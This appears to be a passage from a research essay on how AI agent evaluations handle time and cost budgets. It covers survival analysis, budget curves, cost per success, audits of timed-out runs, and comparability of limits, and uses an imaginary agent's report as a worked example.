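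The unit matters a lot under a fixed budget. If it were 1 minute instead of 10, the schedule would spend 64 minutes on attempts of at most 8 minutes before starting one that was long enough. The versions of the schedule that Jain and Vedam tested solved between 46% and 67% of tasks with Luna but none with DeepSeek, because no attempt was long enough to fit the 11 calls that DeepSeek's fastest success took. I would therefore use such a schedule for agents only when fresh attempts use few resources, outcomes vary widely between runs of the same task, and the unit is at least as long as a typical successful run.

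### Survival analysis and budget curves in agent research

Some researchers already apply these methods to agents, though seldom to the time an agent needs to finish a task. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) calculated Kaplan–Meier curves for 84,540 runs of a test modelled on the marshmallow experiment. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward or wait for a larger one. The study censored runs at step 20 if the agent never took the small reward. The restricted mean time before an agent took it was 16.47 steps. In this study, though, reaching the step limit was the desired outcome.

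Another line of research applies survival analysis to task length. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggested that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. METR's 50% time horizon would then be the agent's half-life. Later analyses concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that the usual curves can't show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. As with restarts, repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations, though Zhao's method assumes that the runs are independent.

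Budget curves are more useful for choosing a limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports how security agents would have performed if they had stopped at lower spending limits. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, success rose with the budget. On a test of defensive work, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while using roughly a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek agents.

If a high share of failed runs reach the limit, that doesn't necessarily mean the limit is too low. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, one model reached the token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but a much larger budget hardly improved its success rate. By contrast, in the Terminal-Bench experiment with longer limits, most agents had few timeouts left at the longest limit.

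Most published results don't allow such comparisons. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agent safety and found that 79 did not distinguish a run that exhausted its budget from one that failed for another reason.

### What a report should contain

A useful report can be short. This one describes an imaginary agent:

```
Runs      400 (100 tasks, 4 runs each)
Limit     60 minutes; the agent knows it
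Endings   208 right, 92 wrong, 16 reported failures,
          72 timeouts, 12 lost to server faults
Right by  10 min: 31%   20 min: 42%   40 min: 50%   60 min: 53%
Cost      $1.00 per right run, $3.25 per other run
          $4.00 per success
Audit     30 timeouts: 11 stuck, 16 slow, 3 unclear
```

The list of endings helps identify what needs repair. When Jain and Vedam doubled the limit to 60 calls on four difficult tasks, none of the 20 runs succeeded after call 30. The harness ended 17 of them because the model had sent three invalid tool calls in a row. The pass rate alone would have suggested only that the tasks were too hard. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) found that only 8.6% of failed runs in a simulated robotics laboratory had used up their budget, so a higher limit could have turned few of them into successes.

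Reporting success rates at several budgets lets readers use the rate for the budget that matches their own deadline. But a curve that has levelled off may still rise later. In the cost example, no more attempts succeed between 10 and 40 minutes, and then another 20% do. A tester who stopped at 30 minutes would have no reason to expect those later successes.

The cost of failed runs is easy to overlook because an agent's successes may be cheap. If a share p of runs succeeds, then

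cost per success = cost of a successful run + (1 − p)/p × cost of a failed run

For the imaginary agent, the failed runs account for $3 of the $4. Hung runs add heavily to that cost because they continue until the limit. A low average cost can also be a bad sign. *GateTruth* (2026), a study of agents that design computer chips, describes a model that cost almost nothing and met none of its eight objectives, apparently because it gave up early.

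To audit the timeouts, testers read the logs of a random sample. They could call a run stuck if it made no progress on the task in the last 20 minutes, and slow if it was still progressing. They have to set this rule before reading the logs, and a second reader should check some of the decisions. A language model could sort the runs first. The judge in *BixBench3* (2026), a computational biology benchmark, already labels repetitive retries and unproductive use of time separately.

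For the imaginary agent, the audit suggests that about 26 of the 72 timed-out runs were stuck, although the true number could be between about 17 and 36. Even this range is much more informative than the number of timeouts alone.

### Objections: cost and comparability

One long run provides the results for every shorter budget if the harness records when each event happened. The result at 20 minutes, for example, is the state of the run at minute 20. But if the tests run only at the end, testers won't know when the agent first reached a correct solution. Jain and Vedam avoided this by testing the code after every action, which takes more computing time.

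This shortcut has a more serious weakness when agents know their limit. An agent with 60 minutes may spend the first 20 exploring, while one with 20 minutes would start writing immediately. The first 20 minutes of the longer run then understate what the agent could do with a 20-minute limit. Bouke found that 90 of the 102 evaluations didn't report whether agents knew their budget. Testers can check for this effect by running some tasks with the shorter limit.

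Measuring what happens after a time limit requires longer runs, but it is enough to continue a random sample of the runs that reach the limit. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs reach a 30-minute limit. Continuing all 200 for up to eight hours in total per run could take another 1,500 machine-hours, while continuing 20 would take at most 150. The sample has to be random because choosing runs that look promising would make the estimate too optimistic.

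Comparability is harder. Bouke counted 17 units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of real time. A limit of 50 steps is much tighter for an agent that reads one file per step than for one that reads ten. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that token counts aren't comparable across models either, and recommends reporting dollars per attempt and per verified success, with the prices used, and success rates for different deadlines. Prices change, and real time depends on the machines and the provider. No single unit works for every purpose, since someone paying for overnight work needs a figure in dollars and someone waiting at a screen needs one in minutes.

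The same nominal budget can allow different amounts of work. The harness in *GateTruth* checks its limits only between steps, so one long model call or tool call can take a run past them. A report should therefore give both the limits and the time and money that runs actually used.
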